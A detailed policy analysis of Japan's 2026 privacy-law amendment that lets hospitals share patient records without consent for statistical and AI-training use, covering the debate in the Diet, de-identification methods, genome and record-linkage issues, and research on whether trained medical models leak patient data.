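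Asking every patient for consent may also produce misleading data, because patients who enroll can differ from those who do not. The PPC did not use this argument in its January paper, but medical researchers have studied the problem, known as consent bias, for decades. *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (Tu, Willison, Silver and colleagues, 2004) reports on research nurses' efforts to get consent from stroke patients at Canadian hospitals. The nurses enrolled 39% of 4,285 eligible patients in the first phase and 51% of 2,823 in the second. Among enrolled patients, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of those not enrolled. Seeking consent cost about 500,000 Canadian dollars over two years.

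If a developer trained software to predict survival after a stroke using only the enrolled patients' records, the training data would include far too few deaths. The software might then give doctors survival estimates that are too high for very sick patients.

This distortion would probably differ in Japan. The APPI protects information about living people, so it does not require consent for the records of patients who have died. Other duties, such as confidentiality, may still apply. A hospital that relied on consent could in principle share the records of all its dead patients but only some of its living ones. Its data would then make strokes look deadlier than they are.

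In *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, Kho, Duffett, Willison and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies. They found that patients who took part differed from those who did not, but the direction and size of the differences varied from study to study. A developer therefore can't correct for the missing patients with a standard adjustment, and may not know who is missing.

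Neither work tested trained software, and the harm from an imbalance in the records would depend on the task. A tumour probably looks much the same in patients of the same age whether they agree or refuse, so a detector might work well despite a modest imbalance. It would work less well if the hospital mostly failed to reach frail patients, whose scans often show several diseases at once. The exception would not remove every imbalance, because it allows hospitals to share records without requiring them to. A developer could still end up with scans mainly from large city hospitals that have the staff to prepare them.

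### What patients could gain

Hisashi Matsumoto, the digital minister who took the bill through the Diet, is a former emergency doctor. In an interview reported in Jiji Press' *New Digital Minister Seeks National Debate on Medical Data Use* (2025), he said he had often been frustrated by how difficult it was to use medical data. He wanted to "lower the hurdle" while protecting personal information, and thought Japan had a huge national interest in getting better at developing drugs. He also called for a national debate on using medical data.

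In the Diet, Matsumoto gave the example of tracking pancreatic cancer through a series of images. A developer might collect earlier scans of patients who were later diagnosed with the disease, and train software to notice changes that doctors had missed. The developer would need scans from many patients and a way to link each patient's scans over time but, as Matsumoto acknowledged, would not need their names.

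On 29 June 2026, while the bill was before the upper house, the government's Regulatory Reform Council said it expected wider use of health data to improve care, support research into drugs and devices, direct medical resources to where they are needed, restrain costs and prepare the country for the next epidemic. The council was writing about health data policy as a whole, so only part of any benefit would come from the exception.

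Keidanren (経団連, 2026), in *Society 5.0 時代のヘルスケア V*, called health data a "social asset" whose value should return to patients and the public, and wanted Japan to move from controlling who may enter the system to controlling what comes out of it. The exception follows these ideas only in part. It limits what a developer may produce, but sets no conditions on whether the product helps patients, what it costs or whether the hospitals that supplied the scans can afford it. A company could use the same exception to make statistics for marketing. The legal justification for the exception is therefore the PPC's claim that statistics do little harm, while the hope of better medicine is a reason for hospitals to use it.

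The argument from benefit also assumes that the consent rule is what holds research back. Keidanren itself blamed several things, including weak governance and a lack of shared systems for connecting data. At the January panel, a representative of Japan's consumer advisers supported wider data use as good for society and individuals, but pointed out that the government had offered only three examples for a related scheme to approve companies' data projects. The representative said that people had long blamed the APPI for blocking such work, and that it would be a pity if the obstacle went away and no projects appeared.

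## The case against including health records

On 18 June 2026, the Japan Association for Medical Informatics and the Japanese Medical Science Federation, an umbrella body for medical societies, sent the PPC a letter warning about the bill. The upper house was debating the bill at the time, and its backers still hoped to pass it that month. The association had proposed the letter. In a covering note to its members, the federation said it wanted both data use and privacy, and understood that the bill was meant to promote data use, but had serious concerns about its effect on privacy. The federation's president and vice-presidents had agreed to the letter urgently among themselves, so it does not reflect a vote by the country's doctors.

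### The medical societies' letter

The societies worry most about losing patients' trust. They wrote that medical researchers were talking with patients and citizens about the use of their records long before anyone spoke of "data science", sometimes backed by special laws or local ordinances. They warn that if the government hurries and patients stop trusting the system, all use of medical data could stall. They cite Australia's My Health Record in 2019 and Britain's National Health Service in 2021 as examples, without giving details. Patients in both countries could opt out, and many did. Japan's exception has no opt-out, so patients who distrust the system might instead tell their doctors less, or hospitals might decline to share records.

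The letter's second objection is that nobody has to check in advance whether the companies receiving the records can keep them safe and will use them honestly. According to the societies, the government's position in the lower house was that the provider, which in medicine means the hospital, should judge the recipient's security, and that the surcharge would deter misuse. But a surcharge comes after the harm, and if a developer sells Hanako Sato's diagnosis, its payment to the state will not make the diagnosis secret again. The arrangement also does not reduce the work of hospitals, many of which may have nobody able to assess a software company's systems.

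The societies also warn that Japan could lose European recognition of its data protection across a wide field. The European Union lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers equivalent to that under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The societies say an earlier amendment of the APPI narrowed the academic research exception and made data security a legal duty to win that recognition for medical research. They complain that the 2026 bill leaves recipients' security to guidelines. The GDPR has its own concession for statistics, but the societies read it as excluding AI. The GDPR also requires data minimisation, which means handling no more personal data than the purpose needs.

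This third objection looks overstated. Article 30-2(14) applies the APPI's security duties to recipients, and the rule that a hospital may share only what the recipient needs is a loose form of data minimisation. The letter also cites no warning from the European Commission, which decides on recognition. The objection about recipients is harder to answer, because a hospital can't assume that a particular company is protecting data just because the law requires it to.

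The societies asked for two changes. First, the law should require medical providers to practise data minimisation, sharing only the data needed, which the societies think would naturally lead to pseudonymised records. Second, it should require security measures from recipients, perhaps through certification or privacy-enhancing technologies, which limit what the use of data reveals about individuals. Neither change would restore the consent requirement, so a hospital group could still send a company 100,000 scans without asking anyone. The government could therefore have accepted at least minimisation and kept the core of its exception.

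### What patients tell their doctors

Opposition politicians went further, and much of their criticism started from the government's answer of 12 May that the exception can cover unpublished medical histories with names attached. A citizen's petition in the papers of the Tottori prefectural assembly (鳥取県議会, 2026) quotes some of the exchanges. Akira Nagatsuma, a lower house member, worried that names, addresses and illnesses would reach companies and even sole traders, and asked whether a leak would not be a serious crisis. Another member, Yuki Waseda, asked on 21 May whether such a law would be the first in the world. Matsumoto, the digital minister, did not deny it and said that Japan was probably out of line with other countries and leaned towards promoting data use.

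The office of Ryo Koriyama, an upper house member, makes the fullest version of the argument in a briefing of 13 June on the Constitutional Democratic Party's website (郡山りょう事務所, 2026). The briefing describes a patient who tells a doctor about a mental illness or a hereditary disease because the listener is a doctor. Criminal law forbids doctors to disclose such secrets, and the hospital has the information only because the patient relied on that protection. Under the exception, the hospital could pass the record to a company after publishing a notice and signing an agreement. Koriyama's office found no equivalent duty of confidentiality, backed by criminal penalties, for the company's staff.

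A patient who expects her record to be shared may not tell her doctor about an abortion or a period of heavy drinking, and the doctor may then treat her on incomplete information. This argument would hold even if the finished model revealed nothing about anyone. The PPC's claim that statistics hardly affect people does not address this harm, which occurs during the consultation, before any statistics exist.

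The argument assumes that patients will hear about the exception and act differently because of it, but the briefing gives no evidence of how many would. Hospitals already send records to contractors and researchers without consent, apparently without deterring many people from seeing a doctor. The exception may attract more attention, though, because both the sender and the recipient must publish a notice of each transfer.

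The Japan Federation of Democratic Medical Institutions (全日本民主医療機関連合会, 2026), an association of hospitals and clinics, also said in a protest of 13 July that lost trust could affect whether people seek care, how their treatment goes and whether they cooperate with research. It added that genetic data concerns a patient's family as well. This complicates consent, because a patient who agrees to share her genome also reveals information about relatives who may not have agreed.

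The federation also fears that companies will use the data to profile people, leading to unfair treatment in jobs, insurance, education and lending. The exception does not permit this, since scoring individuals falls outside the definition of statistical processing. The fear is better founded where records leak, or where an insurer later applies a lawfully trained model to its customers.

Koriyama's office asked the upper house for four changes:

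- The PPC would report its rules on the scope of statistical processing to the Diet before adopting them.
- The law would require providers to delete names and addresses and share as few items as possible, and would require safeguards against re-identification.
- Patients would receive individual notice, and could refuse or have the use of their data stopped.
- Medical and other sensitive data would keep stronger protection, including prior certification, audits and confidentiality duties with penalties.

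A right to refuse would change the scheme most. It would restore much of the control that consent gives patients, but it would also bring back some of the work of contacting past patients that the exception is meant to avoid.

The briefing also objects to the collection of sensitive information that is already public. If someone writes openly about their depression to help other patients, that does not mean they have agreed to let a company collect what they wrote for AI training. The critics' objection is stronger for hospital records, which the patients have not made public.

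### Foreign companies and data sovereignty

Sanseito opposed the bill in both houses on different grounds, which Watanabe reports were digital sovereignty and economic security. Its members and others asked whether businesses with links to foreign intelligence services might obtain Japanese data, whether Japan risked becoming a "digital colony", and whether it needed a register of foreign agents like the one in the United States. The Democratic Party for the People raised similar concerns in the lower house but voted for the bill.

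A critic concerned with sovereignty would want to control who may receive the data, however well hospitals disguise the patients. Suppose a foreign company trains a tumour detector on pseudonymised scans from Japanese hospitals and then sells the detector to those hospitals. Japan would be paying for a product made from its own patients' records, even if no patient lost any privacy.

The government replied that the existing rules on transfers abroad still apply, and that it would work with foreign authorities to prevent an uncontrolled outflow of data. It does not currently plan to refuse data to companies from countries that refuse to share their own data with Japan.

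It also conceded a weakness in enforcement. According to Watanabe, the PPC can serve a surcharge order abroad through consular channels, but collecting the money is difficult if the company has no property in Japan. The surcharge would do little to deter such a company, which supports a narrower version of Sanseito's case. A hospital can avoid the problem by choosing recipients with a substantial business in Japan, but the law doesn't require it to.

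### Lawyers, hospitals and consumer groups

The Japan Federation of Bar Associations has been asking for a separate medical privacy law since 2001. It repeated the request on 16 July in an opinion on a planned national system for pooling health data (日本弁護士連合会, 2026). That system is separate from the amendment, but the opinion sets out when the federation thinks a law may waive consent for medical information. The federation would weigh the need for the data against the harm to patients, giving particular weight to patients' rights. It would consider whether the data has been suitably de-identified, whether a review of purposes and risks has given the use social approval, and whether patients have some substitute for consent, such as an opt-out.

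The statistics exception does poorly on this test. It does not always require de-identification, no outside body approves each project, and patients cannot opt out. The lawyers do not demand consent in every case, however. They point to the European Health Data Space, a new EU system that allows medical AI to be trained on health records but lets patients opt out and requires a public body to approve each use. For the Japanese system, they want patients to be notified individually, not just through a web page. They would also keep hospitals out of the opt-out process, partly because patients find it hard to refuse the people treating them.

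Doctors' organisations have also spoken mostly about this wider system. The bar federation quotes the Japan Medical Association as telling a government panel that distrust caused by haste would be the biggest obstacle to progress. In July 2026 the Association of Japan Medical Colleges (全国医学部長病院長会議, 2026), which represents medical schools and university hospitals, told the government it was willing to supply data. It asked for money, proper anonymization or pseudonymization, secure recipients and a "safe harbor" so that hospitals would not bear the burden of patients' complaints. Its slides cite an operating loss of 50.8 billion yen in fiscal 2024 and an average working week for doctors of 56.4 hours. These conditions resemble the medical societies' demands, and the figures make it doubtful that university hospitals have enough staff to check developers.

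Consumer groups concentrated on enforcement. In April, nine of them submitted an opinion, summarised by the government's Consumer Commission (消費者委員会, 2026), that compared the bill with a 2024 report by the PPC's own expert panel. The panel had thought surcharges could cover data security failures and had considered it essential to let consumer organisations seek injunctions. The bill contained neither measure. In the upper house, the Japanese Communist Party also objected that poor security carries no surcharge, although it causes most of the serious leaks. The government answered that such failures range from deliberate to careless, and that it would be hard to calculate how much money a company had saved by neglecting security.

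After the bill passed, the national federation of consumer groups complained that people would have fewer chances to know how others use their information. According to a Consumer Commission summary, the complaint covered leaks as well as AI. The amendment lets organisations use a substitute for notifying each affected person of a leak, in cases that the PPC's rules will define. Sato might therefore receive no personal notice when her hospital shares her scan, and in some cases none if the developer later loses it.

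Patients' views are harder to establish. The heads of a national federation of cancer patients' groups and of PPeCC, an organisation for people with chronic illness, attended a government meeting on consent-free use of medical data in March 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *健康・医療・介護ワーキング・グループ（第10回）議事録* (2026). Their attendance does not show support or opposition. There also appears to be no published poll of the public on the exception, so neither side can reliably claim a majority. The Tottori petition came from one resident of Kurayoshi, who wanted the prefecture to oppose the bill. The assembly rejected it on 29 June for much the same reasons the government gives, including the limit on the purpose of use and the PPC's supervision.

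### What the critics won and lost

In the upper house committee, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and a small Okinawan group proposed removing sensitive personal information from the statistics exception. This would have kept the consent rules for Sato's scan while leaving the exception for shopping records. It would also have stopped most medical AI developers from using the exception, whether or not the records included names. The committee rejected the proposal on 8 July and approved the government's text.

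The full house passed the bill two days later. Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026) reports that the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai backed the LDP-led coalition. The Constitutional Democrats, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communists voted against, arguing that the revision might still disadvantage the public.

The critics had more success with the non-binding supplementary resolutions, each with 14 items, that each house's committee attached to the bill. The Centrist Reform Alliance opposed the bill but co-sponsored the lower house's resolution with the LDP and three other parties. Seven groups proposed the upper house's resolution. The table compares the resolutions with what various critics had wanted.

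| What critics wanted | In the law | In the resolutions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information left out of the exception | No | The upper house asks the PPC to make it a priority for supervision |
| Names removed in every case | No, though a provider may not carelessly send names that are plainly unnecessary | Both ask for firm measures against identifying people |
| Approval of recipients in advance | No | Both ask for steps against leaks and misuse, but not for approval |
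| Individual notice and a right to refuse | No, only public notices | Both ask for notices that people can easily find |
| Surcharges for poor security | No | The upper house asks for continued review of which violations qualify |
| Lawsuits by consumer groups | No | Both ask the government to keep studying them |
| Diet review of the PPC's rules | No | Both ask the PPC to consult the public and interested groups first |

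The upper house's additions on AI models and on medical records matter most for medicine. On AI, the lower house had asked only for measures against identifying people by matching data with other information. The upper house added the risk from the models themselves, including what they infer. Watanabe traces this wording to expert testimony that training a model does not anonymize its data, and concludes that developers should test what their models reveal. Inference is a broader danger than leakage because a model might infer from a woman's age and prescriptions that she has a rare lung disease, even if her record was never in the training data. Removing names from that data would not prevent this.

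On medical records, the lower house had asked only for adequate security and proper supervision of contractors. The upper house asked for revised medical guidelines and for the government to respect any separate rules in other laws. The second request addresses the critics' complaint that the general privacy law is now looser than the medical data act. Watanabe sees a legislative technique in how the majority refused to put a restraint in the statute and left it to the resolutions and the PPC's rules.

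Such resolutions are addressed to the government, so a developer cannot break one and a patient cannot sue under one. A lower house committee's resolution of 25 April 2003, adopted when the APPI was new, opens by saying that the government should take appropriate measures on the points that follow. The PPC can give a request legal force by writing it into its rules, and members of the Diet can question ministers who ignore it. Watanabe therefore treats the upper house's text as a list of tasks for the regulator and advises companies to prepare for it now.

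The precedent is discouraging for the critics, however. In 2003, committees of both houses asked the government to consider a separate privacy law for medicine without delay. The bar federation points out that 23 years later Japan still has no such law. The medical data act, passed in the meantime, covers certified processing of records for research and does not set general privacy rules for hospitals.

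## Should names be removed before records are shared?

During the lower house debate, members of the Centrist Reform Alliance repeatedly asked the government to make hospitals delete names and addresses from medical histories before sharing them. Matsumoto, the digital minister, refused. According to Watanabe, he said that deletion is easy in structured data, where each item has its own field, but that much of the data is unstructured, such as free-text notes. He argued that a uniform requirement to clean it in advance would put a heavy burden on hospitals.

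The Communist Party continued to criticize the bill while it was in the upper house. On 25 June, an editorial in the party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, called the bill a serious violation of privacy because companies could receive medical histories with names and addresses attached.

The government does not think developers generally need names. Matsumoto conceded this in his pancreatic cancer example, and said the government would ask providers to delete plainly unnecessary items first. The two sides disagree about whether the law should require names to be removed in every case or only where it is easy.

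### What the need test demands

Under the need test in the PPC's October paper, sharing data is illegal only if it is high-risk, unnecessary and not technically difficult to delete. A name attached to a diagnosis is surely high-risk, and a tumour detector does not need it, so whether sharing the name is legal depends on how hard it is to delete. The table applies the test to the CT project. The PPC has not yet published its own examples, so the last column is an inference.

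| Identifier | Does the detector need it? | How hard is it to delete? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and address fields in the patient database | No | Easy | The hospital must delete them |
| Name field in the scan file | No | Easy | The hospital must delete it |
| Name typed inside a radiologist's report | No | Depends on the software available | Unsettled |
| Name printed on the image itself | No | Harder, because software must find it and blank it out | Unsettled |
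| Full date of birth | Age may help, but the exact day does not | Easy to cut to the year | The hospital should probably cut it |

The third condition could make the duty stricter over time without any change to the statute. If hospitals can buy a program in 2030 that reliably finds names in Japanese reports, they will struggle to argue that deletion is technically difficult.

The government plans PPC rules that would also require recipients to have measures for deleting unneeded items as they come across them. This is a useful second check, but by then the names have left the hospital, and an employee of the developer may have read them. A hospital without the staff to clean its reports could instead hire a contractor to do it before the transfer.

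The government left the details to guidelines. Watanabe expects these to encourage hospitals and developers to delete names, pseudonymize records or use privacy-enhancing technologies before training. He advises companies to plan on never handling raw records. He sees a precedent in the PPC's June 2023 warning to OpenAI, which told the company to delete any sensitive information it found, or make the people in it unidentifiable, before turning the data it had collected into a training dataset.

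The earlier warning shows what the regulator prefers, but it is a weaker guide to what the regulator will require. It was based on the rule against collecting sensitive information without consent, which the statistics exception relaxes. The guidelines could also recommend removing names without requiring it, in which case critics would have gained little.

### What removing a name achieves

Removing names makes casual snooping harder. An employee of the developer can't type a neighbour's name into the database, and a thief who steals the file can't immediately tell whose records it contains. But the other details in a record can still single out a patient.

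Suppose two people in a town have the same rare disease, and their records keep only the year of birth and sex. With 80 possible birth years and two sexes, there are 160 combinations. If all are equally likely, the chance that the two patients share one is 1 in 160, or about 0.6%. Even without names, each patient's record is therefore almost certainly unique.

Real diseases are not spread evenly. If this one affected only men within a 20-year age range, the chance of a match would rise to 1 in 20, but each patient would still be unique 95% of the time. Under the original assumption, a patient would have an even chance of sharing a combination with someone else only if the town had about 110 other patients.

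A unique record does not by itself reveal who the patient is. If the town has 40,000 residents spread evenly over the same 160 combinations, 250 people fit each one. A stranger who sees that a woman born in 1961 has the disease cannot tell which of the 250 she is. A colleague who knows about her illness can find her record and read about an abortion or a psychiatric admission that she has told nobody about. Removing names therefore protects patients much better from strangers than from people who know them.

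If the records include the full date of birth, there are about 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex. That is more than the town has residents, and roughly half the residents would be the only person with their combination. Anyone with a list of residents and their birthdays could then match names to many of the records without knowing anything about the patients' health.

Pseudonymized records may still include the full date of birth. The official guidance under the medical data act, reproduced in the Cabinet Office's *次世代医療基盤法に基づく医療情報の仮名加工に関する会議 報告書* (2026), gives an example in which the processor deletes the name and street number but leaves the date of birth unchanged. It adds that cutting the date to the year is desirable when a study of adults does not need more detail. Keeping only the year would not suit every study. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification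 from real or synthetic training data* (2026), which presents software for removing identifiers from medical notes, gives the example of a two-month-old baby. Recording the baby's age as "0 years" removes information that a paediatrician needs.

If the critics had won a duty to pseudonymize, it would have protected patients with rare diseases less than the word suggests. The medical societies requested a duty to delete whatever the project does not need, which would protect these patients more because it also covers birthdays and postcodes.

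### How well software finds names in medical notes

The government's argument about cost is strongest if people have to read every note. If each report takes one minute to check, 100,000 radiology reports would take about 1,670 hours, or most of a year for one full-time employee. If software checked the reports first and sent 5% of them to a person, that person would need about 83 hours. In the exchanges that Watanabe describes, neither side gave the Diet a cost per record.

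Software for de-identifying Japanese medical notes was slow to arrive. Kajiyama, Horiguchi and colleagues (2020) wrote in *De-identifying free text of Japanese electronic health records* that researchers had not studied the problem enough. Results in other languages are only a rough guide, because names, addresses and doctors' shorthand follow local patterns.

*Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* (Mochizuki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for removing names from medical records, used on the notes of cancer patients at two Japanese hospitals. Most software of this kind looks for names and deletes them, so any name it misses stays in the text. This system first replaces every character with an asterisk, then restores dates, medical terms that a language model recognises, and words on a list of safe expressions. A name stays in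 the text only if the system mistakes it for one of these.

The researchers checked 400 of the processed notes by hand and found no apparent names or other direct identifiers. This is encouraging, but even if the 400 were a random sample and the reviewers overlooked nothing, up to about 0.75% of the processed notes could still contain identifiers, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be about 290 of the 38,841 documents in the main analysis. The researchers describe the audit as a sanity check, not a formal test of accuracy.

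The researchers also tested how well the language model labels terms in the original notes. It scored 0.557 on a scale where 1 is perfect, close to the 0.593 for two human reviewers compared with each other. The score does not separate names from other terms, so it does not measure what share of names the model misses. Several of the researchers work for the companies that process the data or sell access to it, and parts of the method are secret because of a patent application. An independent test at other hospitals would be more useful than a larger audit by the same team.

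Developers lose some information with this method. For the main types of cancer, it typically masked 10% to 15% of the characters. It also usually masks expressions of negation and leaves negated findings out of the data it extracts. A developer training a tumour detector needs to know which scans show no tumour, so a system for radiology reports would have to handle negation differently.

*Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (2024) describes a test of name-removal software on 5,042 British reports of suspected side effects from medicines. Annotators had marked only 179 words in the reports as names. The software caught 87% of them, and 94% of those longer than three characters. It missed about 23, so at least 99.5% of the reports had no missed name. Almost half the words it flagged were not names, but these made up only 0.05% of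 the non-name text. Hospital notes may mention relatives and doctors more often, so the same miss rate could leave more names in them.

A hospital could run name-removal software on its own computers, so that no outside company sees the names while removing them. In the MedDeID evaluation, a compact local model was much faster than the large language model it was compared with. The large model also performed poorly on the structured layout of real notes.

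### The government's own answer for certified operators

On 16 April 2026, nine days after the Cabinet approved the bill, the Cabinet Office published its report on pseudonymizing records under the medical data act. It accepts that certified operators may clean free text without a person reading every record, and sets out an example of how to do so:

1. The operator tests the software on enough notes to judge its accuracy, checks the results by eye and has outside experts assess the method.
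2. The software replaces names and insurance numbers with substitutes, and picks out passages that need a human check.
3. Staff read those passages and replace any identifiers they find.
4. If a user later finds an identifiable patient, the user stops using that patient's data and tells the operator, who corrects the record and improves the process.

The Cabinet Office notified certified operators about these methods the same day. Using substitute names instead of blanks makes it hard for a reader to tell a real name that the software missed from the false ones.

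The report sets no maximum miss rate. At an expert meeting in February, participants thought it would be difficult to specify how many notes to test or to supply a standard test set, because hospitals write their charts differently. Each operator must therefore judge for itself when its software is good enough.

The report also suggests first asking whether anyone needs the free text. A hospital could extract the useful facts from Sato's radiology report, such as "suspicious area, left upper lobe, 14 mm", and send those with the scan. The sentence mentioning her daughter by name would stay at the hospital. This would probably be enough for the tumour detector, though a developer of a medical language model would need the full text.

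This approach weakens the government's case against a general duty. The Diet could have required hospitals to use a reasonable method of removing names without requiring them to find every one. The government's concern about burdens is still partly valid for a small clinic with no technical staff. Also, nobody had used pseudonymized data through the certified route by February 2026, so nobody yet knows how the method performs at scale.

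The Cabinet Office tolerates some missed names partly because certified users work in secure systems, are forbidden to identify patients and need a committee's approval. A recipient under the statistics exception may face only those restraints that its contract and the APPI impose, so each missed name carries more risk. But removing names imperfectly is clearly better than sending the reports with every name still in them, as the same hospital might otherwise do.

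### Scans and genomes

It is easier to remove identifying details from Sato's chest scan than from her notes. The image file stores her name and other details in labelled fields, which software can delete. Some machines also print text onto the picture. Under the medical data act's guidance, processors should treat details in either place as they would the same information elsewhere in the record.

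Head scans are harder to de-identify because software can rebuild the surface of a face from them. The guidance requires these scans to be processed if the rebuilt face would identify the patient. According to the guidance, CT and MRI scans contain much less facial detail than photographs, and so need no change if they do not identify anyone. It cites no test of how often face-recognition software can match such scans to photographs. A hospital sharing thousands of head scans would be wise to blur or remove the face first, unless the developer is studying that part of the head.

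With genomes, the data a developer wants is itself the identifier. Japanese rules treat most genome data, including whole genomes and any set of 40 or more independent single-letter differences in DNA, as an official identifying code. Forty differences are plenty to tell two unrelated people apart. If each position has two equally common variants, they have a 0.375 probability of matching at one position and a probability of 0.375 to the power of 40, or about one in 100 quadrillion, of matching at all 40.

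In August 2026, a health ministry panel reviewed the science in a draft report, *ゲノムデータの個人識別性に関する検討について* (2026). It found no new evidence for changing the 40-position threshold or for removing genome data as a whole from the list of identifying codes. It did conclude that two kinds of extract do not identify a person on their own:

- mutations that cells acquire during life, as in a tumour, because they change over time and differ between parts of the body;
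- inherited variants behind single-gene diseases, because unrelated people often share them and they reveal little else.

PPC officials added that such an extract can still count as identifying if a hospital stores it under the same ID number as the patient's full genome, because the hospital can easily match the two.

According to the draft, researchers cannot simply mask the identifying parts of a full genome. Someone looking for the cause of a disease does not know in advance where it lies, so any masked section might contain it. Later discoveries may also make it possible to identify someone from a section that seems harmless today. Because the pseudonymization rules require removing every identifying code, pseudonymizing most genome data would mean deleting it.

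A law that allowed only pseudonymized records under the exception would therefore have excluded most genome research. The need test as passed probably lets a hospital share a genome if the developer needs it to build a general model. Deleting the name would still help, because a stranger would then need a second, named sample or database to identify the patient. But this protection could weaken as more people put their DNA in databases, and a patient cannot change her genome after a leak.

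### Linking a patient's records without her name

Few medical AI projects need to know who a patient is. One exception is software that removes names, because its developer needs notes that contain them, though MedDeID can also be trained on synthetic notes. The more common reason to need identities is to link a patient's records, such as Sato's scan and her later biopsy at another hospital.

Within one hospital, the chart number is enough to link a patient's records. Mochizuki and colleagues used notes that a certified operator had linked by chart number to insurance claims, prescriptions and procedures before removing the identifiers. The linking succeeded for 4,346 of 4,383 patients (99.2%). But the two hospitals used separate chart numbers, so anyone treated at both would appear in the database as two people.

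Two hospitals could link their records with a code instead of a name. Each would put Sato's insurance number through the same hash function, a calculation that always turns the same number into the same code and is impractical to reverse. The company would receive the scan from one hospital and the biopsy result from the other, both labelled with that code. The hospitals would need to add a secret key that the company does not hold, because otherwise the company could calculate the code for every possible insurance number and find the one that matches Sato's code.

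This can fail if Sato changes jobs between the scan and the biopsy, because her insurance number may change. Japan already has a system that solves this problem. According to the Cabinet Office's slides *患者の識別子* (2026), the system finds the oldest insurance number recorded for a person and turns it into a code, so the code stays the same when the insurer changes. Each time the health ministry releases linked data from its public databases, it scrambles the codes again to stop researchers from matching patients across separate projects.

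Only certified operators and the contractors that run public databases may use this lookup system, so an ordinary hospital sharing scans under the statistics exception cannot. The hospital could match patients by name and date of birth before creating the codes, but spelling differences and changes of surname would cause errors. It could instead send the names to the company for matching, which the critics most want to avoid.

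Under European rules, the developer need not see any identifiers. The European Health Data Space allows hospitals to give an insurance number or another patient identifier, hashed if necessary, to the public body that prepares the data. That body links the records, and the developer learns only that two rows belong to the same person. A private intermediary could not easily do this in Japan, because a company that receives records under the exception may not pass them on to another developer.

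The government could open the lookup system to hospitals that use the exception, which would remove the best technical reason for sending names. This would need its own safeguards, because the system handles the insurance history of almost everyone in Japan. A linked record is easier to recognise than either of its parts. A former colleague who remembers only that Sato had a scan in June 2024 and an operation two years later might find her among 100,000 patients, even if a code had replaced her name.

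## Can a trained model reveal its patients?

Committees of both houses heard outside experts on the bill, the lower house on 14 May 2026 and the upper house on 19 June. According to Watanabe, a witness who favoured stronger protection said that training a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) does not anonymize the data. A model trained on personal information does not automatically stop counting as personal information when training ends. Someone might still restore records from it or work out whose records the developer used.

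The government replied that the exception requires developers to process large amounts of personal data until the result is no longer information about an individual. It considered this result more general than pseudonymously or anonymously processed information, and thought the risk of re-identification was extremely low.

This answer concerns only the finished model. The records used to train it are not necessarily safer than anonymized ones, since Hanako Sato's hospital may send her scan and report in a form that people can still trace to her. Even for the model, the government was describing a legal requirement, not a measured result. The comparison works well for a table of averages, but less well for a model that can reproduce parts of its training records.

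### Three kinds of leak

The first kind is memorization. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in its training text. If it has memorized Sato's radiology report, it may complete the opening sentences with the rest of her report. Researchers test for this by giving the model parts of training records and counting how often it continues with, say, 30 tokens in a row from the original. Thousands of reports contain the same stock phrases, so a correct continuation may show only that the model has learned how radiologists write. Researchers therefore also need to compare the results with those for patients whose records the developer left out of training.

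Membership inference is an attempt to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Models often make more confident predictions about records they were trained on, especially when they are overfitted, meaning they have learned the quirks of their training data at the expense of general patterns. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) describes the standard attack, which Shokri and colleagues introduced in 2017. The attacker trains several "shadow" models on data they control, compares each model's confidence on records it was and wasn't trained on, and uses the difference to judge whether the target model was trained on a given record.

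Researchers often measure such attacks by AUROC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. An AUROC of 0.55 means that, given a random training record and a random outside record, the attack scores the training record higher 55% of the time. The number of training records an attack detects with few false alarms matters more to a patient, because an attack with a low AUROC may still identify a few people reliably.

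The third kind is attribute inference, which means working out a hidden fact about a patient from other facts. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A good model should predict tuberculosis from a cough and weight loss. If it predicts tuberculosis from only high blood pressure and knee pain, it may have memorized that patient's record. Researchers can hide a diagnosis and check whether the model predicts it more often for patients in the training data than for others. They can also change an identifying detail, such as age, and see whether the prediction disappears.

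A tumour detector can leak less than a language model because it outputs only marks and scores, so it cannot reproduce the text of a radiologist's report. But an attacker who obtains its parameter file can examine the detector's internal calculations as well as its outputs. A company that sells the detector as an online service can keep the file private, whereas one that installs it in hospitals may have to give them a copy.

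### Models trained on coded records

Hospitals store much of a patient's history as codes for diagnoses, drugs, procedures and test results. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next codes in such a history. They could check the model for memorization because its training data, MIMIC-IV, is a public database of de-identified American hospital records.

The researchers first gave the model only a patient's age and had it generate many possible histories. They flagged a patient if more than 30% of these histories contained a sensitive diagnosis related to infectious disease, substance abuse or mental health. With age alone, they flagged nobody. When they gave the model the first 50 codes of each patient's record, after removing any that directly revealed the condition, they flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions. About 72% of these flags were correct,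 although only 6% of the patients tested had such a diagnosis. However, they missed almost 89% of the patients who had one.

These results show that the model can infer sensitive facts, but not that it remembers patients. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the histories it generated for a 48-year-old who had come to the emergency department after falls. The record gave little other reason to suspect alcohol, so the researchers marked the case for further checks. When they changed the patients' ages in two other examples, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions for people of nearby ages, which points to a general pattern.

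The team also tried membership inference on 10,000 samples, using up to 1,024 tokens of each patient's history. Patients in the training data scored slightly higher than other patients, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A larger comparison of training patients and outsiders followed in November 2026. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the coded histories of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients. They gave it parts of the histories of 3,000 training patients and 3,000 others, and had it predict the next 100 tokens. More context improved its predictions for both groups. The model did better on training patients only when it had a long stretch of history, and then by only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, or less than one extra token in 100.

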